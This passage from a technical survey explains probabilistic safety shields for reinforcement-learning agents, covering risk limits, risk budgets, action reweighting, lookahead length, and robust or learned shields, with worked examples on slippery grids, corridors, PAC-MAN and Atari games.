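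Jansen and colleagues consider a test that could make a fixed limit trustworthy. It assumes the agent will make the worst possible choices in all later steps, instead of the safest ones. If an action passes, its risk stays below the limit whatever the agent does next. But the test may block every action. On the slippery strip, an agent at W could always walk onto tile 1 later and stand there until it slid into the lava. If the test counts enough steps, it therefore rates even standing on firm ground as almost certain to end in the lava.

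Their warehouse experiment shows what a relative shield can do when danger concentrates in a few places. A fork-lift truck has to collect packages and bring them to an exit, through corridors that may be too narrow for trucks coming the other way. The area near the exit is the most crowded. Without a shield, the truck completed 16% of its training episodes successfully. With a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, it completed 31%, and with one at the nearest eight, 71%. The other 29% presumably ended in collisions, since the task as they describe it ends with either a full delivery or a crash. (Their PAC-MAN results have more to do with how far the shield looks ahead, which is the subject of the next section.)

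### How permitted risks add up

Both tests evaluate one decision at a time, assuming that the agent will make the safest choice at every later step. But the agent can instead take another permitted risk on its next turn, and more on later turns.

If an agent makes twenty independent decisions, each with a 5% chance of harm, every decision stays within a risk limit of 0.05. But the agent avoids harm in all twenty with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so its overall chance of harm is about 64%.

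The same thing happens in the corridor. Under a limit of 0.25, the agent can fetch something from cell 5 at a risk of 0.2 with the random pursuer from the first section. If it makes five such trips and meets a new pursuer on each, its chance of being caught at some point is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%.

The survey uses a tiny model to discuss the problem. In it, the agent can repeatedly choose between two actions, A and B. The designer wants the probability of harm within four steps to be at most 0.1, and the agent meets this requirement if it takes B at most once. This leaves open whether the shield should allow B when the agent reaches the second state.

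The shield could allow B, because the agent can still take A from then on and meet the requirement. It could instead allow B only once. Or it could forbid B altogether, which works in this model but would often leave an agent with no actions in other models.

The survey chooses to always allow B, but acknowledges that the same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent may take B four times. If each B causes harm with probability 0.1, the probability of harm at least once is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%.

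They defend their choice, though, by objecting that a shield with a memory forbids actions because of earlier risks "even when those risks were successfully averted". An agent that took B and came through unharmed is in the same position as one that took A. If B is acceptable for the agent that took A, it is hard to see why it should be forbidden to the one that took B.

Whether the limit should count risks the agent has already survived depends on what the limit is for. Those risks are irrelevant if it describes only the danger the agent faces from now on. But suppose an operator sends out 1,000 drones and wants at most 100 to crash. If each drone takes B twice, about 190 crash. A limit on the whole mission therefore has to count the risks that the surviving drones took, because other drones took the same risks and crashed.

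Heck and colleagues favor the whole-mission reading, but they prove that it has a drawback. In their example, the agent's probability of reaching a bad state must be at most 0.5. Its first step takes it to one of two states with equal probability. In each state, it can choose an action that is always fatal or one that is harmless.

An agent that picks the fatal action in only one of the two states stays within the limit, but one that picks it in both is certain to die. When an agent is about to pick the fatal action in the first state, the shield cannot determine what it would have done in the second. If the shield allows the fatal action in both states, it fails to protect an agent that picks both. If it blocks the fatal action in one state, it interferes with an agent that would have picked only that one. So no shield can enforce such a limit on every agent without interfering with some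 agent that already stays within it.

Heck and colleagues then build shields that give up part of one goal. Their pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest behaviour in every branch it hasn't seen. This guarantees that the overall risk stays within the limit, but in their tests the shield allowed the same actions as a classical shield, which accepts no risk. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in the unseen branches and adds up the extra risk along the path the agent actually takes. Once the total exceeds the limit, it permits only the safest actions. In the tests it blocked few actions, all clearly dangerous, but its safety guarantee is weaker.

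They also build shields step by step from records of what agents did. These shields keep the overall guarantee and allow much more than the pessimistic shield does, but building a permissive one can take many records.

### Carrying a risk budget

A shield can also enforce an overall limit by giving the agent a risk allowance and deducting each risk it takes. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) does this by expanding the agent's state to a pair $(s, q)$, where $q$ is the probability of harm that the agent may still incur. At the start, $q$ equals the overall limit $p$.

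Whenever the agent acts, it also decides how much budget it will have in each state that could come next. Two conditions restrict this choice:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, q'(s') \le q, \qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

Here $q'(s')$ is the budget it assigns to the next state $s'$, and $\beta(s')$ is the lowest risk achievable from there. The condition on the left requires that the new budgets not exceed the old one on average. The condition on the right prevents the agent from entering a state with less budget than the safest behaviour there would need.

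The slippery strip shows how the agent uses its budget. Suppose $p = 0.3$ and the agent wants to cross from W to E. It steps onto tile 1 with its full budget of 0.3. Moving east from there leads to lava with probability 0.1 and to tile 2 with probability 0.9. The agent has to assign the lava a budget of 1, because harm is certain there, and this uses up $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. The remaining 0.2 goes to tile 2, so the budget there can be at most $0.2/0.9 \approx 0.222$. This is enough, since the lowest risk from tile 2 is 0.19.

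By the same arithmetic, the agent has a budget of at most 0.136 on tile 3 and about 0.04 when it reaches E. It can't cross back, because standing on tile 3 requires a budget of at least 0.1. A fixed limit of 0.3 per action would let it cross any number of times. Two crossings have a 47% chance of ending in the lava, and ten have a 96% chance.

The agent may still be able to use leftover budget by randomising. With a budget of 0.04 at E, it could step back onto tile 3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise stay put, provided that it keeps no budget if it stays and takes the safest route off tile 3 if it steps back.

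The overall bound follows from the two conditions. The budget starts at $p$ and can't rise on average, so its average never exceeds $p$. Because the budget is 1 in an unsafe state and at least 0 elsewhere, its average is at least the probability that the agent has come to harm. That probability is therefore at most $p$. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the bound holds for any policy the agent learns inside the shield, both during and after training.

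The method works only if the lowest risk from the starting state is no higher than the overall limit, $\beta(s_{\text{init}}) \le p$. An agent that begins on tile 1 has a lowest risk of 0.1, so no shield can hold it to a limit of 0.05. If the condition holds, the agent always has a permitted action, because its risk budget always covers the safest one. The gust that pushed the agent into a trap under the fixed limit doesn't trap it here, because the agent must set aside at least 0.1 of its budget for tile 1 before it makes the exposed move, which is enough for it to get back.

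The designer also has to know the parts of the environment's behaviour that matter for safety, which the three authors call a strong assumption. The values of $\beta$ must not be too low either. The usual method repeats the earlier recursion until the numbers stop changing much, and it approaches the true risk from below. On the strip, the estimate for moving east rose from 0.1 to 0.19 to 0.271. If the calculation stopped early, the shield would let the agent enter states that are too risky, so the authors compute an upper bound instead.

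They tested the shield on several grids. On a nine-by-nine grid with bombs, the agent moved in a random wrong direction with probability 0.1, and the overall risk limit was 0.05. On a twenty-by-twenty grid with lava, the probability was 0.04 and the limit was 0.01. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on every grid and earned close to the highest possible reward on the bomb and lava grids. On the lava grids it took much longer to learn than an unshielded agent. The unshielded agent went straight up, close to the lava, while the shielded one had to find a bridge or a way round.

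*RECREG* (2026) bounds the total another way, by giving each step its own allowance and requiring that the allowances add up to no more than the overall limit. The proof needs a similar starting condition, namely that a backup policy can stay within the overall limit from every starting state. For a limit of 0.05, the allowances might start at 0.025 and halve at each step. The tenth step would then get about 0.00005, so an agent on a long mission soon has little freedom to take risks.

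Budgets can also work without a known model, but the guarantee is weaker. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the computed lowest risk with an estimate learned from experience. Its bound is on the expected cost, meaning the average harm over many runs, and is only as reliable as the estimate. If the agent has less budget than the estimated minimum, the shield picks the action with the lowest estimated risk.

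### Reweighting actions instead of blocking them

The methods so far rule some behaviour out. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, leave every action that has some chance of being safe available and change how often the agent takes it. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability with which the agent's own policy picks action $a$, the shielded policy is

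$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}\, \pi(a \mid s).$$

The numerator is the probability that the action is safe. The denominator is the average of that probability over the agent's own choices. Actions safer than average become more likely, and less safe ones become less likely.

The safety probabilities come from a short logic program that the designer writes. In one of the paper's examples, a car's sensors report an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, and a rule assigns a probability of 0.9 to a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. The designer needs only rules about what is dangerous, not a full model of the environment.

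Suppose an agent picks among three actions with equal probability, and the actions are safe with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. After reweighting, it picks them with probabilities of about 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, which raises its chance of a safe step from 0.6 to 0.7. Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never lowers this chance, whatever the agent's original policy.

If the three actions are safe with probabilities of only 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the reweighted policy is the same as before, because only the ratios matter. Reweighting raises the chance of a safe step from 0.02 to about 0.023. Unlike a hard limit, the formula still defines a policy in this state, and unlike the relative test with $\delta = 0.5$, it still gives the best action the highest probability. But the agent still takes the worst action a sixth of the time, when always taking the best would raise the chance of safety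 to 0.03.

If all three actions are equally likely to be unsafe, reweighting leaves the policy unchanged. But if none has any chance of being safe, the formula divides zero by zero, so the designer still needs a fallback.

Yang and colleagues tested their shield on a 15-by-15 grid where the agent collects stars and must avoid stationary fires. They combined the reweighting with a penalty that trains the agent's own policy to be safer. They counted violations during training and scaled the counts from 0 to 1. With reliable moves and perfect sensors, the violation score was 0.90 for the unshielded agent and 0.00 for the shielded one.

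With random moves, the results were quite different even with perfect sensors, because knowing exactly where the fires are doesn't help much if the agent can't be sure where its next step will take it. The unshielded agent scored 0.89 and the shielded one 0.42. A shield that only rejects unsafe actions scored 0.58. Reweighting without the extra penalty scored 0.53, so the penalty accounts for a good part of the improvement.

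### A windy grid and a slippery cliff

Two experiments show what happens when an agent learns under a fixed risk limit. In the survey's second demonstration, a drone delivers a package on a grid with buildings, and in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone in a given direction. The shields assessed risk over 20 steps and used limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

The unshielded drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With a risk limit of 0, it learned to fly all the way around the buildings and earned a lower final reward. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them.

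The gust probability of 0.05 helps explain this. If one gust is enough to push the drone into a wall, the move has a risk of at least 0.05. That exceeds a limit of 0.03, and it meets a limit of 0.05 only if nothing else can go wrong in the remaining steps. On a route slightly further from the wall, where a crash takes two gusts in a row, the probability falls to 0.0025, which can satisfy both limits.

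Lower limits led to fewer violations during training. With the two shields that allowed some risk, the drone learned faster and earned a higher reward than with no shield or a limit of 0. It lost little by staying away from the walls, and it no longer had to explore the most dangerous routes.

Pranger and Könighofer used shields with stricter limits, 0.01 and 0.001, on their slippery cliff above lava, the world described earlier with a 0.1 chance of slipping. They set no cap on the number of steps. Each shield forced the agent to keep a minimum distance from the lava that depended on the limit. Two slips in a row have a probability of 0.01 and three have a probability of 0.001, so a limit ten times stricter should keep the agent roughly one more row of tiles away from the lava.

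With either shield, the agent reached a high reward early in training, averaged over five runs. It still fell a small number of times. A risk limit above zero allows this because training repeats the same small risks. For example, one decision with a 0.001 risk of falling in each of 5,000 episodes would produce about five falls.

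## Shields that look too few steps ahead

The shields on the slippery cliff calculated risk over an unlimited number of steps. On larger grids, designers usually limit the calculation to a fixed number of steps, called the lookahead. The shield may then allow a step into a trapped state because the harm comes after the lookahead ends, even if the model is correct and the agent starts somewhere safe.

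### Why designers limit the lookahead

One reason to limit how far ahead a shield looks is that the probability of harm over a long enough run is often one, so a fixed risk limit would block every action. Jansen and colleagues give two more.

Errors in a shield's model accumulate as it looks further ahead. One shield for PAC-MAN used a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned from observations in small mazes, so its probabilities were only approximate. Suppose a model puts the risk of each step at 0.001 when it is really 0.002. Over 10 steps, the model predicts a risk of 1% and the true figure is 2%. Over 200 steps, it predicts 18% and the true figure is 33%.

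A short lookahead also makes the model smaller. The calculation can ignore any ghost too far away to reach the player within the lookahead, and the player can only get to a few places in ten steps. Jansen and colleagues therefore computed the shield separately for each state, using only the part of the model within range. This gave them many models of roughly a million states each instead of one with $10^{12}$. Their largest maze still took 269,426 separate calculations and about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

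### A step that looks safe in the corridor

Suppose the agent is in cell 3 and the pursuer is five steps from the junction, so $d = 3$ and $k = 5$. The agent can still walk out to the shelter. If it instead moves one cell deeper while the pursuer approaches, the state becomes $d = 4$, $k = 4$, which is one of the trapped states found earlier. The agent can still delay capture for another 12 turns by retreating to cell 8.

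A shield with a lookahead of ten blocks an action only if the pursuer could then force a capture within ten turns, counting the current one. The step into cell 4 takes one turn and the capture takes 12 more, so the capture comes on turn 13 and the shield allows the step.

If the agent keeps going deeper and the pursuer keeps coming, the next turns look like this:

| Turn | $d$ | $k$ | Turns until forced capture | Moves the shield allows |
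|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | none, the agent can escape | all three |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | all three |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 | all three |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 10 | none |

The shield first reports danger at $k = 2$, two turns after the trap closed. It gives no partial warning before then, because its list goes straight from three moves to none. A relative risk test wouldn't help, since the ten-step calculation gives all three moves the same risk on every turn in the table.

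How far ahead would the shield have to look? Let $k$ be the pursuer's distance before the agent takes the bad step. That step uses one turn and brings the pursuer to $k - 1$. From there, the pursuer needs $k - 1$ moves to reach the junction and eight to reach the back wall, so the total is

$$1 + (k-1) + 8 = k + 8.$$

For $k = 5$, the lookahead has to be at least 13. This shield's lookahead of 10 is enough only for $k \le 2$, so the shield does nothing about a pursuer further away. It detects 15 of the 36 trapped states in the earlier table.

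A lookahead of 17 covers every case, though, because the agent can't go deeper than cell 8. A step can therefore only lead into a trap if the pursuer is at most eight steps from the junction afterward, which means it was at most nine steps away before. By the same argument, the lookahead needed in a corridor of $L$ cells is $2L + 1$. A corridor of 40 cells would need a lookahead of 81, even though the mistake is still a single step.

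The hardest traps to detect are the roomy ones, where the agent can delay the harm for a long time. A dead end one cell deep needs a lookahead of only three steps.

A shield with a lookahead of ten is equivalent to stopping the backward algorithm after ten rounds and treating every state not yet added as safe. A designer can check whether the lookahead is long enough by running one more round. If that round adds no states, no later round will, and a longer lookahead would change nothing. In the corridor, the last new state appears in round 16. The check is less useful when chance is involved, because the computed risks can keep rising slowly for a very long time.

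### Ten-step shields in PAC-MAN

Jansen and colleagues' PAC-MAN experiment used a lookahead of ten steps. The player earned 10 points for each dot and lost 1 for each step. The game ended when the player collected every dot, which earned another 500 points, or was caught, which lost 500. The learning agent was simple, and its inputs were the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away.

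The results cover 300 training episodes in each of four mazes:

| Maze | Ghosts | Win rate, no shield | Win rate, shield | Score, no shield | Score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −359.6 | 535.3 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | −195.6 | 253.9 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −220.8 | −40.5 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −129.3 | 339.9 |

Against one ghost, a hopeless player usually won once it had the shield, but against four it almost never won, with or without the shield. Jansen and colleagues explain that three or four ghosts encircle the player, and that a ten-step shield can't prevent this for long enough to finish the game. Encirclement resembles the corridor because the ghosts can cut off the exits while they are still some distance away, and a ten-step calculation may not detect the danger until the player is nearly surrounded.

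Scores still rose with the shield in every maze. In the largest one, almost every game ended with a capture, which subtracted 500 points, so an average score of 340 means the player had gathered about 840 points by then, compared with about 370 without the shield. The shield helped the player escape many close encounters, which gave it time to collect more dots.

The short lookahead may not have caused all of the decline. Jansen and colleagues don't report results for the same mazes with a longer lookahead, and the mazes with more ghosts were also bigger. A bigger maze has more dots, so the player has to survive longer to win, and this alone would lower the win rate.

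Another of their shortcuts may have contributed. To save time, they computed the risk from each ghost separately and then combined the results. Suppose the player is in a passage with a ghost approaching from each end. The player could escape either ghost alone by running the other way, so each computed risk is low. The combined risk is therefore low too, even though the player is trapped between them. A longer lookahead would not necessarily fix this.

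### Searching ahead in Atari games

The PAC-MAN shields rely on a model built in advance. No complete models exist for Atari 2600 games, which researchers run on an emulator, a program that imitates the console. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) therefore used the emulator itself as the model in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*. These games aren't grid worlds, but the shield works on the same principle and has the same limit.

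Before each move, the shield tries sequences of actions in the emulator and then rolls the game back. It allows an action if at least one sequence starting with it stays safe for the whole lookahead. The agents rank all their actions, so the shield carries out the highest-ranked one it allows.

The number of action sequences to search grows exponentially with the lookahead. With $n$ actions and a lookahead of $H$, there are up to $n^H$ sequences. Atari games have up to 18 actions, which makes about 1.9 million sequences for a lookahead of five and 3.6 trillion for a lookahead of ten. The shield usually avoids most of this work by first simulating what the agent would do and searching for alternatives only if that leads to harm.

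The tests covered six trained agents and 42 safety rules in 31 games. Giacobbe and colleagues call a rule shallow if an agent that breaks it could always have avoided the violation by acting differently in the last ten frames.

With the shield, every agent obeyed all four shallow rules. A conference poster by Giacobbe and colleagues lists them: not overheating the gun in Assault, not stepping out of bounds in DoubleDunk, a fuel rule in Gravitar and not surfacing too early in Seaquest. The main experiments used a lookahead of five, but three was enough for these rules. Before shielding, every agent had let the gun overheat at some point, even though it could always have prevented this by not firing.

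The shield did much less for the other rules. Without it, there were 24 rules that no agent satisfied, and with it there were still 22. In Bowling, for example, one rule forbids missing all the pins, but the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames earlier. By the time a five-step search finds the miss, it is too late to correct the throw. The shield would have to look hundreds of frames ahead, which is infeasible if each extra step multiplies the number of sequences to check.

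If every sequence leads to harm, the shield returns control to the agent's own policy. This still satisfies the formal guarantee, which only requires the agent to take a safe continuation if one exists. Once harm is unavoidable within the lookahead, any action meets the guarantee. In the corridor, a five-step shield of this kind would return control when the pursuer was already in cell 3, and from then on the agent would act as if it had no shield.

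### How much difference the lookahead makes

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing the lookahead when the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. Their program estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience and updates the shield as more data comes in. They trained agents in five small environments with lookaheads from 6 to 200 and a risk limit of 0.05, and repeated each run 100 times.

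Two of the environments show the effect clearly. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between two roads at the start and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but may end in a slip. In "gravity", the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in, with a probability that rises as the agent gets closer. The table gives the final policy's reward and the probability that an episode is unsafe.

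| Lookahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, lookaheads of 6 and 75 steps gave the same reward and the same 40.1% as having no shield. Somewhere between 75 and 100 steps, the shield counted enough of the danger to block the risky road, and the problem disappeared. This suggests that most of the risk lies near the end of the road. A designer who tried 25, 50 and 75 would have seen three identical results and might well have concluded that the lookahead didn't matter.

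In the gravity environment, the change was gradual, and safety came with a large loss of reward. But the longer lookahead may not be the only cause. When Brorholt and colleagues gave the shield the true probabilities, the final policy earned 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe episodes. With estimated probabilities and a lookahead of 100, it earned only 8.27 at a similar level of safety. The shield uses the worst probabilities consistent with its estimates, and the effect of this pessimism probably accumulates over 100 steps. Jansen and colleagues warned that errors could accumulate, though here they make the shield too strict.

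The lookahead had little effect on safety in the other three environments. In one of them, a simulation of two aircraft, episodes last only 20 steps, so looking further ahead than that is redundant.

Robots show a similar trade-off. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a network to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would get through the next $H$ steps without a failure. A bad foothold may not make the robot fall until several steps later, so a short lookahead misses the fall. Longer lookaheads were better at preventing these delayed failures, but they made the network harder to train and could make it overcautious in unfamiliar conditions. During training, Ju and colleagues also gave less weight to failures further in the future, because their link to the earlier state is less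 certain.

### Making a short lookahead safe

The lookahead can vary by state. In the corridor, the required value is $k + 8$, which changes with the pursuer's position. *Conflict-Predictive Variable Horizons in Multi-Drone Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies this idea to groups of drones. Each drone predicts when it might conflict with another and extends its lookahead to cover that time, within a fixed minimum and maximum. If the space around it is clear, it uses the minimum to save computing time.

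These predictions can be wrong, so the paper's safety proof doesn't rely on them. The proof holds for any lookahead between the minimum and the maximum, given its other assumptions. A missed conflict means the drones pass closer to each other, but they still don't collide.

A different solution is to check the state where the lookahead ends. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) deals with controllers that plan a short way ahead, carry out the first few actions and then plan again. A plan can be safe up to its last step and still leave the system in a state where harm is unavoidable. The paper's method accepts only plans that end in a state from which the system can provably stay safe.

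In the corridor, the shield that keeps the agent in the winning region needs a lookahead of only one turn. It blocks the step from $d = 3$, $k = 5$ into cell 4 even though the capture is 13 turns away.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly uses a precomputed safety controller to keep the agent safe, and uses lookahead only to help it choose well among the safe actions. A short lookahead can therefore make the agent's choices short-sighted, but not unsafe.

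But someone has to find the set of safe end states first, and on a large grid a short lookahead was supposed to avoid that calculation. Yin, So and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Beyond the Horizon* that practitioners rarely use such sets, or long enough lookaheads, because both are difficult to apply. The paper's method instead trains a network to approximate the safe set. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) does something similar for Atari games, using learned estimates of the harm beyond the simulated steps. Either method lets a shield account for distant harm with little extra computation, but if the network wrongly rates a trapped state as safe, the agent can still walk into it.

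## Wrong models, hidden information and other agents

A shield with unlimited lookahead can still let an agent walk into a trap if its model of the environment is wrong. In the corridor, suppose the pursuer can move two cells per turn, but the model has it moving only one. The pursuer can come $2d$ cells closer in the $d$ turns the agent needs to reach the junction, so the agent is sure to escape only if $k > 2d$. The shield still applies the old rule, $k > d$. It treats 28 of the 64 combinations in the earlier table as safe, and 16 of those are traps.

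When $d = 4$ and $k = 7$, for example, the shield allows every move because the lead is 3. But even if the agent turns back immediately, it reaches the junction on the same turn as the pursuer.

### A world that changes

A model that is right at first can also become wrong later. Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023), in *Fear Field*, tested this on a version of Frozen Lake, a grid world in which a robot crosses ice from one corner to the opposite corner without falling into a hole. Their grid was ten cells by ten, with 16 holes. For the first 350 episodes, each action moved the robot one cell. Then the ice became slippery, and each action moved it an extra cell in the same direction. Later the ice returned to normal.

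The shield looks one step ahead, using a small neural network to predict where each move will take the robot. Suppose the ice changes when the robot is two cells west of a hole. The network still predicts that a move east will end in the empty cell before the hole, so the shield allows it, and the robot slides into the hole. The shield can repeat this error until the program retrains the network on 1,000 recorded steps.

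Fear Field adds a safety margin for this period. When the robot lands somewhere unexpected, the method measures the distance between the predicted cell and the actual one, and forbids every cell within that distance of a hole. In the example, an error of one cell rules out the cell next to the hole, so the shield blocks the move east. The margin disappears once the predictions have been right for 800 steps in a row.

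Over 50 trials, the average rate of unsafe states was 0.77% without a shield, 0.0156% with an ordinary shield and 0.0018% with Fear Field added to the shield. The ordinary shield had no violations before the ice changed. With Fear Field, the robot avoided every hole in 60% of the trials. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues attribute the remaining falls to errors in the retrained network. The margin can't help if the first slippery move ends in a hole, because there is no earlier error to measure.

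The extra caution can also create traps. On a path one cell wide between two rows of holes, every cell is next to a hole. If the margin appears while the robot is on this path, the shield blocks every move along it, including the way back. In the experiments, the robot took longer to find a new route after the change. In two of the 50 trials, it never settled on a route once the ice was normal again. The network had not updated properly, so the robot kept landing in holes and never collected the data needed to correct the network.

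All moves in this test were deterministic, so one unexpected outcome was enough to show that the model was wrong. When moves are random, an unexpected outcome may be due to chance, and the designer needs many observations to tell whether the model is wrong.

### Planning for every model that fits the data

Suppose each tile on the slippery strip has a 0.1 chance of sending the agent into the lava, and a designer who doesn't know this estimates the chance from ten trials. There is a 35% chance that the agent never slides in those trials. A shield built on the resulting estimate of zero would treat the strip as safe.

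Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single estimate with a range. Their program tries every action in every state many times in a simulator and works out an interval for the probability of each possible result. It then computes the lowest risk from each state under the worst probabilities that the intervals allow:

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, \beta(s').$$

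Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions that fit the intervals, and $\beta$ is 1 in an unsafe state. The agent then carries a risk budget, as in the earlier method for known models, but this budget must cover the worst case in the set.

On tile 1 of the strip, the safest plan is to go straight back west, and its risk is the chance of a slide. The table shows what the designer would know about that chance after different numbers of trials, based on the type of 95% interval that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use.

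| Trials | Slides seen | Single estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.31 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 |

If the agent starts on tile 1 and the overall limit is 0.15, the designer can't build a robust shield from 10 or 100 trials, because the worst-case risk is above the limit. With 1,000 trials it is possible. The true risk was 0.1 all along, so the trap existed only because of missing data. (In practice the intervals are wider still, because the stated confidence has to cover every transition at once.)

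Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, any policy that follows the shield stays within the overall limit in the real environment. The guarantee holds with the same confidence as the intervals, for example 95%. Under mild assumptions, the shield also allows every policy that is safe for all models in the set, so it is no stricter than necessary given the data.

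The method needs a simulator, where falling into lava does no harm. The designer also has to know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that a possible transition can have, because never seeing a transition doesn't prove that it is impossible. A trapdoor that opens on average once in 10,000 steps has about a 90% chance of staying shut for 1,000 steps.

The experiments covered PAC-MAN, a media-streaming task and a grid with bombs, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level whenever the program could build them, but it couldn't build them for a slippery version of PAC-MAN when there were few samples. A shield that used single estimates often earned high rewards, but it frequently missed the safety level with a small or moderate number of samples. As the number of samples grew, the robust shields' rewards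 approached those of a shield with the true model.

Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. That is enough to detect a bad shield but not a small excess risk, so the main support for the robust shield is the proof.

### Learning the model while acting

A designer without a simulator has to collect the data in the real environment, where mistakes have real consequences. Brorholt and colleagues designed their adaptive shields, described earlier, for this situation. By default, their program re-estimates the transition probabilities and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes.

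At the start there are no data, so a cautious shield has to allow for any probability of a slide on the slippery strip, from just above 0 to almost 1. Every action on tile 1 then has a worst-case risk near 1, so the tile counts as a trap under any reasonable risk limit.

In the experiments, the cautious shields mostly used their fallback rule before the first update. This rule allows any action whose risk is close to the lowest available. On the strip, it would allow all three actions, since their worst-case risks are nearly equal. The agent would then have almost no protection when information about its environment is most limited.

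A cautious shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to correct the shield's risk estimates. Suppose the estimated risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. The shield blocks the action because the upper figure exceeds the limit. The agent then never takes the action, so the estimate never narrows, even if the true risk is 10%. An optimistic shield would use the lower figure and let the agent collect data by taking the action, but the true risk might be 30%.

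Brorholt and colleagues break this circle by letting the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose at random from all its actions. That makes about five unprotected choices in an episode of 100 steps, so the method can't guarantee safety during training. Without this exception, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions, and in two of the five environments it missed better routes.

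The guarantee for the finished model is also limited. Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the probabilities. The estimates from all three approach the true values if the agent tries every transition often enough, but only one method provides intervals with a known confidence from a finite amount of data, and it isn't their default.

In most environments, the adaptive shields still led to about as many violations as a shield that used the true probabilities. Improvement was slowest in the aircraft simulation, where the other aircraft moves at random and the program needs more data to learn its behaviour.

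More frequent updates didn't always help. With an update every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the final policy was less safe in the aircraft simulation (12.9% unsafe episodes compared with 7.0%) and on a grid where the agent has to get around a predator without slipping towards it (9.7% compared with 4.0%). In the gravity environment it was safer, with no unsafe episodes compared with 8.2%, but its reward was −2.32 instead of 12.92.

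Brorholt and colleagues give a possible reason for the aircraft result. The agent finds an imperfect route early, and this route looks safer than the others only because the agent has more data about it. The shield then keeps the agent on it. Early updates may make this worse by locking in the choice sooner, although the experiments don't isolate that effect.

Both methods assume that the environment stays the same, so neither handles the changing ice. Suppose the program has recorded 1,000 steps on a tile and no slides, and then the ice changes so that half of all steps end in a slide. After 100 more steps, the running average is about 50 slides in 1,100 steps, or 4.5%, when the true rate is now 50%.

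### Recording mistakes after they happen

A designer who has no model can still build a shield from a record of the agent's mistakes. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) store each catastrophic action in a table, together with the state in which the agent took it. The shield then stops the agent from repeating that action in that state. Their method, ShieldPPO, adds this shield to PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The agent has to make each mistake once before the shield can block it.

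The test used a grid that has no lava in about 94% of episodes and has lava in varying places in the rest. The agent can't see the lava, but it receives a code that identifies the more common layouts. ShieldPPO was the only algorithm that reliably learned the best policy, and all the others repeated at least one mistake within 200 episodes. Two versions of a very cautious algorithm made fewer mistakes overall, but only because their agents almost never moved. When ten agents shared one table, they learned the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

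In that test, stepping into the lava was both the mistake and the harm. In a trap, the harm can come long after the mistake. In the corridor, the mistake is the step from $d = 3$, $k = 5$ into cell 4, which comes 12 turns before the capture in cell 8.

If the table records only the last action, the new entry is "stand still in cell 8 with the pursuer in cell 7". The next time the agent is in that position, the shield blocks standing still, so the agent walks into the pursuer instead, which adds a second entry. Both entries are correct but don't help, because the agent had no good action left by then. (Once the table covers every action in a state, ShieldPPO switches to a default policy.) The step into cell 4 isn't in the table, so the agent can take it again.

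Shperberg and colleagues describe the same problem with a chain of states that the agent can't leave, where the real mistake is the action that leads into the chain. They avoid the problem by assuming that the agent is told which action caused the harm. Running a simulator backwards could identify the action that made the harm unavoidable, or experts could investigate, as they do after aviation accidents.

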